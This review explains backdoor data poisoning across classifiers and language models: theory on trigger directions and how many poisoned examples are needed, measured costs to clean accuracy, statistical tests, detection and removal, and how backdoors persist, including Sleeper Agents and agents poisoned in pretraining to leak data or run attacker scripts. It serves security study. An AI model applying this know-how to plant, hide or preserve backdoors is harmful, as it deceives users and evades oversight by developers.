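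If the clean data doesn't vary in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however short it is. Suppose all clean points lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. Lifting a point slightly off the sheet puts it where no clean point can be, so poisoned labels don't conflict with clean ones. Image data often lies close to such a lower-dimensional surface, which may be why triggers that people can't see sometimes work. But the result describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, and gives little indication of how much data a model needs to learn a very short trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold et al., 2025) also points out that "keeping pace" allows the risk to be larger by any constant factor, so an attack may count as successful even if the backdoor often fails.

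### Room for a backdoor

The mixture formula assumes a learner that can fit any pattern. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a family of models with limited flexibility can fit a backdoor. They defined the family's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that its models can label in any combination while still labeling clean inputs correctly with probability 1.

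Take a linear classifier with three input numbers. It computes

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. Suppose $x_1$ measures how dog-like a photograph is and $x_2$ how cat-like, while $x_3$ is zero in every clean photograph. The clean data then fills only two of the three dimensions. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, a cat at $(1, 4, 0)$ scores $-3$. A trigger that sets $x_3$ to 1 changes the score to $w_3 - 3$, so with $w_3 = 5$ the score is 2 and the classifier answers "dog". Changing $w_3$ has no effect on any clean photograph.

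If clean data uses $s$ of a linear classifier's $d$ dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$, which is 1 here. If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger. Manoj and Blum also proved that a random trigger works with high probability when there are many more dimensions than the data uses, so the attacker needn't know which directions are free.

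If the clean photographs fill all three dimensions, the classifier already uses $w_3$ to label them, so changing it mislabels some of them. Manoj and Blum proved that linear classifiers have zero capacity if the boundary passes through the origin and the data is spread throughout a solid convex region. With zero capacity, no number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor that the model learns without making errors on the poisoned training set. An attacker who accepts some errors on clean inputs might still plant a partly effective backdoor.

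When there is enough capacity, the number of random poisoned examples that suffices is of the order

$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the backdoor's permitted failure rate and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample spoils the attack. VC is the model family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The classifier above has a VC dimension of 3. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5 percent, the formula gives 20 × (3 + 3) = 120 examples, times an unspecified constant.

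The size of the clean training set doesn't appear in this formula. The same 120 examples would be 1.2 percent of a training set of 10,000, or 0.0012 percent of one of 10 million.

In some cases a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor without changing a model's answers on clean inputs. Peinemann and colleagues studied linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation. The penalty is a sum of squares, so it splits into one part for the directions that clean data uses and another for an unused direction that contains the trigger. Training then solves two separate problems, and the best poisoned model gives exactly the same answers on clean inputs as the best clean model. The single example must be strong enough to plant the backdoor, and they didn't examine whether a filter would catch such an unusual example.

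### Where the conflict is sharpest

A small or tightly constrained model may have to choose between fitting the poison and fitting the clean data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, examined this choice by minimising

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta L(\text{poisoned data}) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\beta$ is the weight on the poisoned examples, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. They raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1 and watched how quickly the model learned the backdoor. In a two-dimensional example, a classifier with a strong penalty learned the backdoor only when $\beta$ reached 1, where poisoned examples count as much as clean ones. With a weaker penalty, the classifier learned it at a low $\beta$.

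The strong penalty discouraged the more complicated decision boundary needed to learn the backdoor. On image datasets, Cinà and colleagues found settings at which clean accuracy was high and the backdoor was ineffective. A constrained model may therefore keep its clean accuracy by failing to learn the backdoor. The attacker can respond by adding more poison, but that makes clean accuracy harder to maintain. In one comparison in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a backdoored model's accuracy on a set of clean images fell from 99 to 92 percent when the poisoning rate rose from 5 to 10 percent.

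*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies a defense that penalizes how sharply a model's output changes with its input. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which closely describes very wide neural networks. The penalty suppresses poison but also reduces the model's ability to fit ordinary data.

Faint triggers cause more conflict because they leave poisoned inputs close to clean ones. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in training but kept it fixed at test time, as it might be for an attacker limited to a small sticker on a road sign. They poisoned 5 percent of a training set drawn from two CIFAR-10 classes. Clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, in both a simple linear classifier and ResNet-18, a common image network.

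Their theory explains this for linear classifiers. A cat image with a faint trigger and the label "dog" is almost a mislabelled clean cat, so training on it weakens the weights that distinguish cats from dogs. If those weights were exact, shrinking them all by the same factor wouldn't change any predicted label. But weights learned from limited data also contain random error, which doesn't shrink with them and so has more influence on the classifier's score. In the CIFAR-10 example, which had about one input dimension for every three training examples, this error accounted for about 20 percent of the score's variance. Classical analysis assumes far more examples than dimensions, so it treats the error as zero and doesn't predict the drop in accuracy.

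A stronger training trigger didn't always give a stronger backdoor. For training with squared error, Flynn and colleagues found that the average weight in the trigger's direction is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the training trigger and $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. The weight grows at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. If the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and the weaker trigger at test time may then have too little effect. Wang and colleagues found that longer triggers always help, but they used the same trigger for training and testing.

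Correctly labelled poison, such as triggered photographs of dogs that keep the label "dog", doesn't conflict with the clean data. But the training set then contains no triggered cats, so a model can fit every example and ignore the trigger. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, identified three conditions under which the model learns the backdoor anyway:

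- the trigger makes a cleanly trained model doubt the correct label;
- it looks similar on different photographs;
- it works as a shortcut, meaning that the model responds to it in much the same way with or without the rest of the photograph.

Yu and colleagues bounded both kinds of error. If the attacker poisons a fraction $a$ of the target class, the error on clean inputs is at most

$$\frac{4-2a}{1-a} \times (\text{error on the poisoned training set}) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

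where $N$ is the number of training examples. The main term in the bound on the backdoor's failures is proportional to $1/a$. Raising $a$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts $1/a$ from 10 to 2, but raises the factor on the clean error from 4.2 to 6. An attacker with correct labels may need a large $a$, which leaves fewer ordinary dogs for the model to learn from.

The clean bound is too loose to predict an accuracy loss of a few points, because its factor is 4 even with no poison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends the bound to training sets that include computer-generated images. The extended bound keeps the same factor and adds a term for how much the attacker's surrogate model differs from the victim's model.

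### Do these results apply to large neural networks?

Much of this theory relies on assumptions that large networks don't meet. Manoj and Blum assume that training reaches zero error, whereas a language model may process each document only once and never fit its training text exactly. The bounds above cover only two labels, and Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker adds the same trigger to every input. They also proved that, for generative models, a trigger always succeeds if it lies in a direction where the clean data doesn't vary. But a trigger phrase in a language model can appear in many contexts, which a fixed shift of the input doesn't describe well.

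Some of the formulas also give useless numbers for large networks. The formula for the number of poisoned examples depends on the network's VC dimension, which grows with its number of weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the formula gives billions of examples, but 250 documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The bound from Yu and colleagues needs many more training examples than classes × width² × depth². For 10 classes, a width of 1,000 and a depth of 10, that product is a billion, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

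Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, addressed one difference between linear models and neural networks, which is that networks learn which features of the input to use. They studied a single artificial neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{k}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + b$$

If $k = 0$, this is a linear classifier. Otherwise, the squared term responds to a feature of the input, given by the direction $u$. In their model, training on clean data leaves $k$ at zero, and adding poisoned data makes it non-zero, which turns the squared term into a detector for the trigger.

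The detector lets the attacker use a weaker trigger. For a linear classifier, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate is proportional to $r^{-1/2}$, where $r$ is the poisoning rate, so cutting the rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong. If the neuron has learned the trigger as its feature, the strength is proportional to $r^{-1/4}$, and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik also trained full networks, and those that learned their own features needed weaker triggers at every poisoning rate tested.

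According to Seddik and Seddik's formula, the best trigger direction is one in which clean data varies little. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues also found this. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite when they discuss the formula, but this appears to be a mistake.

In both versions of the neuron, the average clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $r^2$ when $r$ is small. The poison shifts the boundary so that one class loses almost as much accuracy as the other gains. An owner who checks only the average could therefore miss a change that they would see by checking each class separately. This cancellation depends on the model's two equally common, symmetrical classes, so it may not hold for other data.

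Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible explanation for why the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays roughly constant, but it explains this only partly. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows 10,000-fold, the poisoning rate falls by the same factor, and their formula requires a trigger 10 times as strong. That is less than the 100-fold increase a linear classifier would need, but the language models learned the same trigger from the same number of poisoned documents with no increase in its strength.

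## How much clean accuracy is lost in experiments?

Backdoors that work almost every time often lower clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Losses of two to four points occur mainly with linear classifiers, attacks that change only labels, and some text classifiers. Many of the smaller losses are hard to distinguish from random variation, and accuracy on one class of inputs can fall sharply even when the average loss is small.

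### Image classifiers

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested three classical methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Two of the methods, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM), are linear classifiers. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees. Khan and Abusaqer planted the backdoor by stamping a small white square on 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training images and labeling them class 0.

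The attack success rate was at least 96.7 percent in all 18 combinations of dataset, method and poisoning rate, and clean accuracy loss was below one point in 16 of them. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST with 20 percent poison. With 5 percent poison, the same classifier lost only 0.5 points and the attack success rate was already 99.3 percent, so the extra poison barely helped the attacker.

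Khan and Abusaqer also gave random wrong labels to images without adding a trigger. This lowered accuracy much more. With 5 percent of labels wrong, the linear SVM lost 5.15 points on Fashion-MNIST, and with 20 percent wrong, logistic regression lost 7.05 points on MNIST. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points.

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found even smaller losses in neural networks. It compared six backdoor attacks with an unpoisoned ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned network scored 95.3 percent and the attacked ones 94.7 to 95.4 percent. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the unpoisoned network scored 70.2 percent and the attacked ones 69.4 to 70.5 percent. But some of these backdoors were weak. One that slightly warps the image worked on only 29 percent of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 20 percent on ImageNet, so its small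 effect on clean accuracy is less impressive.

In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) propose the Density-aware Sample-specific Attack, which is designed to protect clean accuracy. It computes a different faint alteration for each image, intended to move the image to where clean images are rare. On CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 0.5 to 5 percent, the attack success rate was 97.8 to 100 percent and clean accuracy was 90.6 to 91.3 percent. They describe clean accuracy as within 1 to 2 percent of an unpoisoned model's, but their results tables include no unpoisoned model, so readers can't calculate the exact loss.

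Wang, Li and Wong tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and only one steadily reduced clean accuracy as the poisoning rate rose. With BadNets, accuracy was 91.3 percent at the lowest rate and 92.1 percent at the highest. For one attack, at two poisoning rates, their tables give the same accuracy and success rate, to two decimals, for CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, which looks like a copying error.

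Attackers who can change labels but not images have a harder task, because the poisoned images look the same as clean ones. Jha, Hayase and Oh studied this case in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023). Their attack, FLIP, first trains models on images that contain the trigger. It then searches for wrong labels that, on unaltered images, would change a model's weights in a similar way.

FLIP was tested on CIFAR-10 with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, and the results were averaged over ten runs. When 1 percent of the labels were changed, the attack success rate was 87.2 percent and clean accuracy fell by 0.65 points. Changing 2 percent raised the success rate to 99.4 percent and the loss to 1.70 points, and changing 3 percent raised them to 99.8 percent and 2.51 points. The paper's abstract gives the loss at 2 percent as 1.8 percent, probably because it expresses 1.70 points as a share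 of the original 92.38 percent accuracy. When the trigger was three altered pixels, changing 3 percent of the labels lowered clean accuracy by 3.65 points, and the backdoor worked only 29.9 percent of the time.

### Text classifiers

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, kept all labels correct and put triggers into the target-class texts that were least typical of the class according to a surrogate model. With one trigger, a Biblical writing style, clean accuracy stayed at around 90 percent on all three datasets as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5 to 10 percent. The attack success rate was close to 100 percent on IMDB film reviews with only 1 or 2 percent poison, but it reached only about 60 percent on a hate-speech dataset with 10 percent poison.

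The difference in clean accuracy is larger at 2 percent poison. BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, lost 0.2 points on the film reviews and 4.2 points on the hate-speech data.

| Data and model | Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy, before → after | Loss (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random forest | White square | 20% | 100% | 94.75 → 94.25% | 0.50 | Khan and Abusaqer |
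| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | White square | 5% | 99.3% | 76.65 → 76.15% | 0.50 | Khan and Abusaqer |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | White square | 20% | 99.4% | 76.65 → 73.35% | 3.30 | Khan and Abusaqer |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 0.1% | 100% | 95.3 → 95.2% | 0.1 | Lukas and Kerschbaum |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | BadNets | 0.3% | 97% | 70.2 → 70.2% | 0.0 | Lukas and Kerschbaum |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | DSA | 1% | 100% | not given → 90.6% | unknown | Wang, Li and Wong |
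| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Labels only, wave trigger | 2% | 99.4% | 92.38 → 90.68% | 1.70 | Jha and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Labels only, pixel trigger | 3% | 29.9% | 92.57 → 88.92% | 3.65 | Jha and colleagues |
| IMDB reviews, BERT | Biblical style, correct labels | 2% | 99.0% | 93.0 → 92.8% | 0.2 | Kirci and Gursoy |
| Hate speech, BERT | Biblical style, correct labels | 2% | 21.0% | 90.4 → 86.2% | 4.2 | Kirci and Gursoy |

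### Which losses could be chance?

A measured accuracy depends partly on which items happen to be in the test set. If the true accuracy is $a$ and the test set has $n$ items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 95 percent accuracy on 10,000 items, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 0.22 points. If two models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.31 points, so a loss has to exceed roughly 0.6 points to be distinguishable from chance variation. The 0.1-point loss for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is far below that.

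Khan and Abusaqer used only 2,000 test images, so their figures are less precise. The linear SVM's largest loss was 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points by the same method. A loss 2.4 times its standard error would be fairly strong evidence of a real loss by itself, but this was the largest of 18 results, so luck may have exaggerated it. Three of the 18 poisoned models scored higher than the unpoisoned ones, by three images at most.

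A paired test is more sensitive because it compares two models on the same items. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the untouched model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the attacked model gets right. Then

$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Suppose $n$ is 10,000, $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 30. The loss is 0.30 points and the standard error is 0.095, so the loss is probably real, though it would have looked like noise if the two models had been tested on separate sets of items. If $b$ is 200 and $c$ is 170, the loss is the same but the standard error doubles to 0.19, and chance is a plausible explanation. Researchers need each model's answer to every item for this test, because the two accuracy figures alone don't give $b$ and $c$.

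Even a paired test shows only whether these two models differ. Training also involves chance, for example in the starting weights, the order of the examples and the choice of which ones to poison. Two models trained on the same clean data with different random seeds will disagree on some items. To find out whether the poison itself lowers accuracy, researchers have to train several models with and without it and compare the averages, but Khan and Abusaqer used a single seed. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between the averages of ten runs of each kind would have a standard error of 0.09 points. A loss of 1.70 points, as with FLIP, would then be clearly distinguishable from chance.

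A single failed training run can make poisoning seem to reduce accuracy much more than it does. In one of Kirci and Gursoy's tests on short film reviews, the language model RoBERTa had a clean accuracy of 49.9 percent, compared with 92.2 percent without poison, and the backdoor didn't work. The same attack left accuracy above 92 percent when they used other methods to choose which texts to poison, so the training run probably failed for reasons unrelated to the poison.

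### Harm that the average hides

On the hate-speech data, the unpoisoned RoBERTa model scored 90.5 percent, but the poisoned ones scored exactly 86.0 percent in 13 of 16 settings. This is probably because 86 percent of the test comments are harmless and these models labeled every ordinary comment harmless. If so, the loss of 4.5 points means that they no longer catch any hate speech.

Label-only attacks may also concentrate their harm in one class. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), an audit of FLIP, examined an attack meant to make a model classify trucks with a trigger as deer, and found that 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels were on pictures of trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so about 26 percent of the trucks had a wrong label, although the overall poisoning rate was 3 percent. Since the ten classes are the same size, an average accuracy loss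 of 2.5 points could mean a loss of 25 points on trucks and none on the other classes.

Accuracy scores can also miss false triggers, in which a backdoor fires on an ordinary query. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that make language models send out private data through the tools they use. In tests on 5,000 ordinary queries, backdoors with a one-word trigger fired on 0.8 to 1.2 percent, depending on the model. The rate was 0.2 to 0.3 percent with two-word triggers and 0.1 percent with four or five words. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1 percent. But even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 1,000 false triggers a day in a service that handles a million queries daily.

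The planted behaviour can appear at much higher rates on inputs without the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) planted the same behaviour in the language model Qwen3-8B with different trigger phrases. With phrases that resembled formatted instructions, the behaviour appeared on 94 to 95 percent of inputs with the trigger and on 0 to 18 percent of those without it. With medical phrases, it appeared on 28 to 29 percent of inputs without the trigger, close to the 32 percent for a model trained to show the behaviour with no trigger.

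### Language models

Clean accuracy is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier, because a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt. For the backdoor that switches from English to German, Souly and colleagues defined clean accuracy as the share of outputs generated without the trigger that stay in English. This measure shows whether the backdoor stays hidden but not how well the model still performs, since a model that answered every question wrongly in English would score 100 percent.

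They also measured near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model did not switch when given a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. A low score means the model has learned the trigger only roughly. The backdoor may then fire by accident, and a defender is more likely to find it because a guess needn't be exact.

Poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged in these tests but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered quickly when training continued on clean data. An attacker may therefore benefit from placing the poison early in training. In a Llama model fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger, clean accuracy was 100 percent and near-trigger accuracy was 93 percent, so near-triggers set off the backdoor 7 percent of the time.

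Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter models on eight standard benchmarks of general ability. Scores changed by −1.0 to +0.6 points. On the benchmark with the largest change, the untouched model's published score differed by 1.5 points from its score when the test was repeated. The poisoned model had also received 995 steps of clean training after only five poisoned steps, which gave it time to recover.

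The results for Llama depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Souly and colleagues compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and another fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder questions), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
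| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC Easy than the original model, but 25 points higher than the clean fine-tuned model. The second comparison is the better measure of the poison's effect because both models were fine-tuned. Part of the drop from the original occurred because the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions, which left the models with trouble answering with a single letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model may have done better than the clean fine-tuned one because its training data was more varied.

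They tested only one poisoned model in this way, with 100 questions per benchmark, so most of these scores have standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The rise in refusals from 29 to 39 percent could easily be chance, but the rise from 6 percent in the original is too large to be chance. Tests of scientific knowledge alone would have missed that larger rise, which shows why a few benchmarks aren't enough. The four tests used here don't cover long answers, programming, other languages or long conversations.

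Some studies use an even narrower measure. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains its metrics with an example in which a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The model's clean accuracy on these questions is about 88 percent. If that figure stays the same after poisoning, the backdoor is well hidden on this task, but the model's other abilities could still have changed.

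### Is the loss a rule?

Random label errors in linear classifiers and the FLIP attack both reduce clean accuracy, but not all backdoors do. When the trigger is distinctive, the model is flexible and the poisoning rate is no more than a few percent, the loss is usually under one percentage point and often too small to measure. Random forests also lost very little, even at a 20 percent poisoning rate. For language models, experiments so far show no clear loss from the poison itself, but they cover few models and a narrow set of tests.

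There are exceptions among large models too. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested backdoors in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Image triggers that had worked poorly with 1 percent of the training data poisoned all became reliable at about 5 percent, but performance on clean inputs varied notably between triggers.

Whether an owner would notice a loss also depends on what they can compare the model with. An owner who has an unpoisoned copy can test both on the same items and detect a loss of a few tenths of a point. But one who trained on poisoned web data may never have had such a copy, and so couldn't know that the model would otherwise have scored half a point higher.

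### More poison is harder to remove but easier to detect

Attackers have another reason to limit the amount of poison, even if clean accuracy barely changes. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that more poison makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

To remove a backdoor, they fine-tuned the model on a small set of trusted images. This changed the model's internal representations of images but kept its weights close to their old values. They counted a model as repaired if the attack success rate fell to 5 percent or less and clean accuracy dropped by no more than 2 points. To detect a backdoor, they searched for a pattern that would make the suspect model, but not its repaired copy, give a particular label. They scored the detector by how often it ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

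With five poisoned images in CIFAR-10, BadNets had an attack success rate of 69 percent and a detection score of 0.56, barely better than guessing. With 20, the success rate was 99 percent and the detection score 0.80. Adding more poisoned images made little difference to detection, but repairing the model then reduced its clean accuracy more. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point for a model trained with ten poisoned images and by nearly 2 points for one trained with 2,000. Both losses were far larger than the 0.1 points by which BadNets itself lowered clean accuracy with 50 poisoned images.

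None of the data poisoning attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum tested was both hard to remove and hard to detect. They designed one of them to get around their own defences by splitting a large trigger into several small ones. It kept a success rate of at least 35 percent after repair but was easy to detect. Attacks were harder to remove and to detect when the attacker also controlled the training. In CLIP, a larger model that links images with text, fully removing some backdoors lowered clean accuracy by up to 8 points, though the detector still found them reliably. Lukas and Kerschbaum planted the ImageNet and CLIP backdoors by fine-tuning clean models, and they caution that training from scratch might give different results.

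DSA is a possible exception to this trade-off. Wang, Li and Wong applied a defence that fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate afterwards was 88 percent with 5 percent poison, 79 percent with 1 percent and 60 percent with 0.5 percent, so more poison made the backdoor harder to remove. On traffic signs, however, the backdoor survived best at the lowest poisoning rate, where the attack success rate was 71 percent, against 52 percent at the highest. DSA also escaped Neural Cleanse, an older detector that looks for a single small pattern effective on every image. Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector outperformed Neural Cleanse in their own tests, but it also searches for one constant pattern, and DSA alters each image differently.

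## Why can poisoned data not reach a model that is already fixed?

Poisoned data changes a model only through training, so data that appears after the last training run cannot change it. But freezing the weights also preserves any backdoor already in them, and developers or customers often train a finished model again.

### After the last training run

Suppose the owner of the cat and dog classifier collects the training data on 1 March. If an attacker publishes stamped cat pictures labelled "dog" on 2 March, the classifier's weights and answers stay the same, however many pictures the attacker publishes.

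Poisoned data must be in place before the developer collects the training data, which can be months before training ends. A model in use may still read a poisoned web page as input, but that doesn't change its weights.

### What "fixed" can mean

People call a model fixed for several reasons, and each one stops different attackers.

| Why the model is "fixed" | Whom this stops | What remains possible |
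|---|---|---|
| The owner has stopped training it | Anyone who can only supply data | Overwriting the weights, or poisoning a later training run |
| It is compiled for a device | Someone who has the file and wants to fine-tune it | Altering or replacing the file |
| It runs on a server, behind an interface | Users, who can't read or change the weights | Tampering by staff or intruders |
| Its file must pass an integrity check | Someone who changes the file after the owner records its hash | A backdoor that was there before, or a change in memory after the check |

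Li and colleagues base their objection about reach on compiling. A compiled file contains what the device needs for inference and usually omits the parts used only in training, such as the code that computes gradients. This makes retraining difficult but doesn't protect the file. They could turn compiled files back into a graph of the network's operations, and in 54 of the 116 phone apps they examined, an attacker could easily replace the model.

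A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the owner approved, so an integrity check will pass even if that file already had a backdoor.

### Why clean training can weaken a backdoor

A backdoor present when the weights are frozen will stay in every unaltered copy of the model. But developers often train a model in several stages, so a backdoor from an early stage has to persist through the later ones.

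If poisoned training leaves the toy classifier with a weight of −3 for "looks like a cat" and 5 for "has a red icon", a cat photograph stamped with the icon scores −3 + 5 = 2, and the classifier outputs "dog". If the owner then continues training on clean photographs, the icon weight stays at 5 because none of them contains the icon, but training on the clean cats lowers the cat weight further. Once it reaches −6, a stamped cat scores −1 and the classifier outputs "cat", so training on data without the trigger has disabled the backdoor. With an icon weight of 10, the backdoor would have survived, because the stamped cat would still score 4.

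More generally, let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean data and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data, the backdoor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and weakens it if they point in opposite directions, as in the toy classifier. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on its initial strength and on how well the gradients agree. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant, and found that backdoors survived better when either was higher.

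Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measured the agreement between two gradients as a cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For an ordinary backdoor in a language model, the cosine was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 70 percent. With a trigger chosen to raise the cosine to 0.60, the success rate stayed at 100 percent.

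The drop to 70 percent is odd, because by the formula above even a cosine of 0.20 should strengthen the backdoor. But the formula describes only one small step. For larger changes in the weights, Cui and colleagues derive a bound with an extra term that grows with the square of the change, and weak agreement between the gradients may not offset it. They also measured the gradients only at the output of the final layer.

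### How well does clean training remove backdoors?

Early results on image classifiers suggested that fine-tuning on clean data could weaken a backdoor. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on poisoned data and then fine-tuned them on a clean set a quarter of the size. On flower photographs with a black square as the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 75 to 8 percent for ResNet-50 and from 65 to 18 percent for NasNet. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

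Some of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors. A clean classifier that is 88 percent accurate and spreads its errors evenly over the four wrong classes would give the attacker's label to 3 percent of these images. Such errors account for a good part of the 8 percent but little of the 18 percent. Truong and colleagues also found that retraining sometimes failed against strong triggers that covered the whole image.

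In *Sleeper Agents*, which is unrelated to the *Sleeper Agent* attack on images, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. They were most likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, removed backdoors better than the other methods, especially in small models. The experiment did not test whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

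Souly and colleagues measured how quickly a backdoor fades. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its initial training on clean text. In one test, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the success rate only as much as going from 10 to 100.

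They also compared three ways of mixing the poison into the training data. All three gave success rates near 100 percent at first, but the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One method's success rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 steps. A success rate measured just after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate on Llama close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Examples that contradicted the backdoor worked in much smaller numbers. About 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. To write such examples, a defender must know what the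 backdoor does, though not what triggers it.

An attacker might try to avoid this by placing poison at the end of a training run. In the Llama tests, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well when the learning rate was constant. The attack failed when the learning rate fell steadily during the run, because the last examples then hardly changed the weights.

A short round of clean fine-tuning may not weaken a backdoor. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one epoch on clean data left the average attack success rate at 99 percent across 17 small language models. The models had already learned the clean task, so the extra training probably changed their weights very little.

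A targeted edit worked much better. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models to find a word from the trigger, then alters the early layers so they no longer respond to that word. This lowered the average attack success rate to 14 percent, and 14 of the 17 models passed a combined test of backdoor removal, accuracy and text quality.

In most models, the method either removed the backdoor or left it intact, depending on whether it found the right word. In one case it chose "capital", which left the backdoor in place and almost destroyed the model's ability to answer its ordinary questions, which were about capital cities. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model in a way that hides the trigger from the method.

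### From pretraining to a finished agent

Many language models now work as agents, running commands or using other tools. Their developers first pretrain them on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and then apply supervised fine-tuning. Next, they train the models on which of two answers people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for completing tasks. An outsider can usually influence only the pretraining text.

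Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data remains in the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and used only clean data in all later training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

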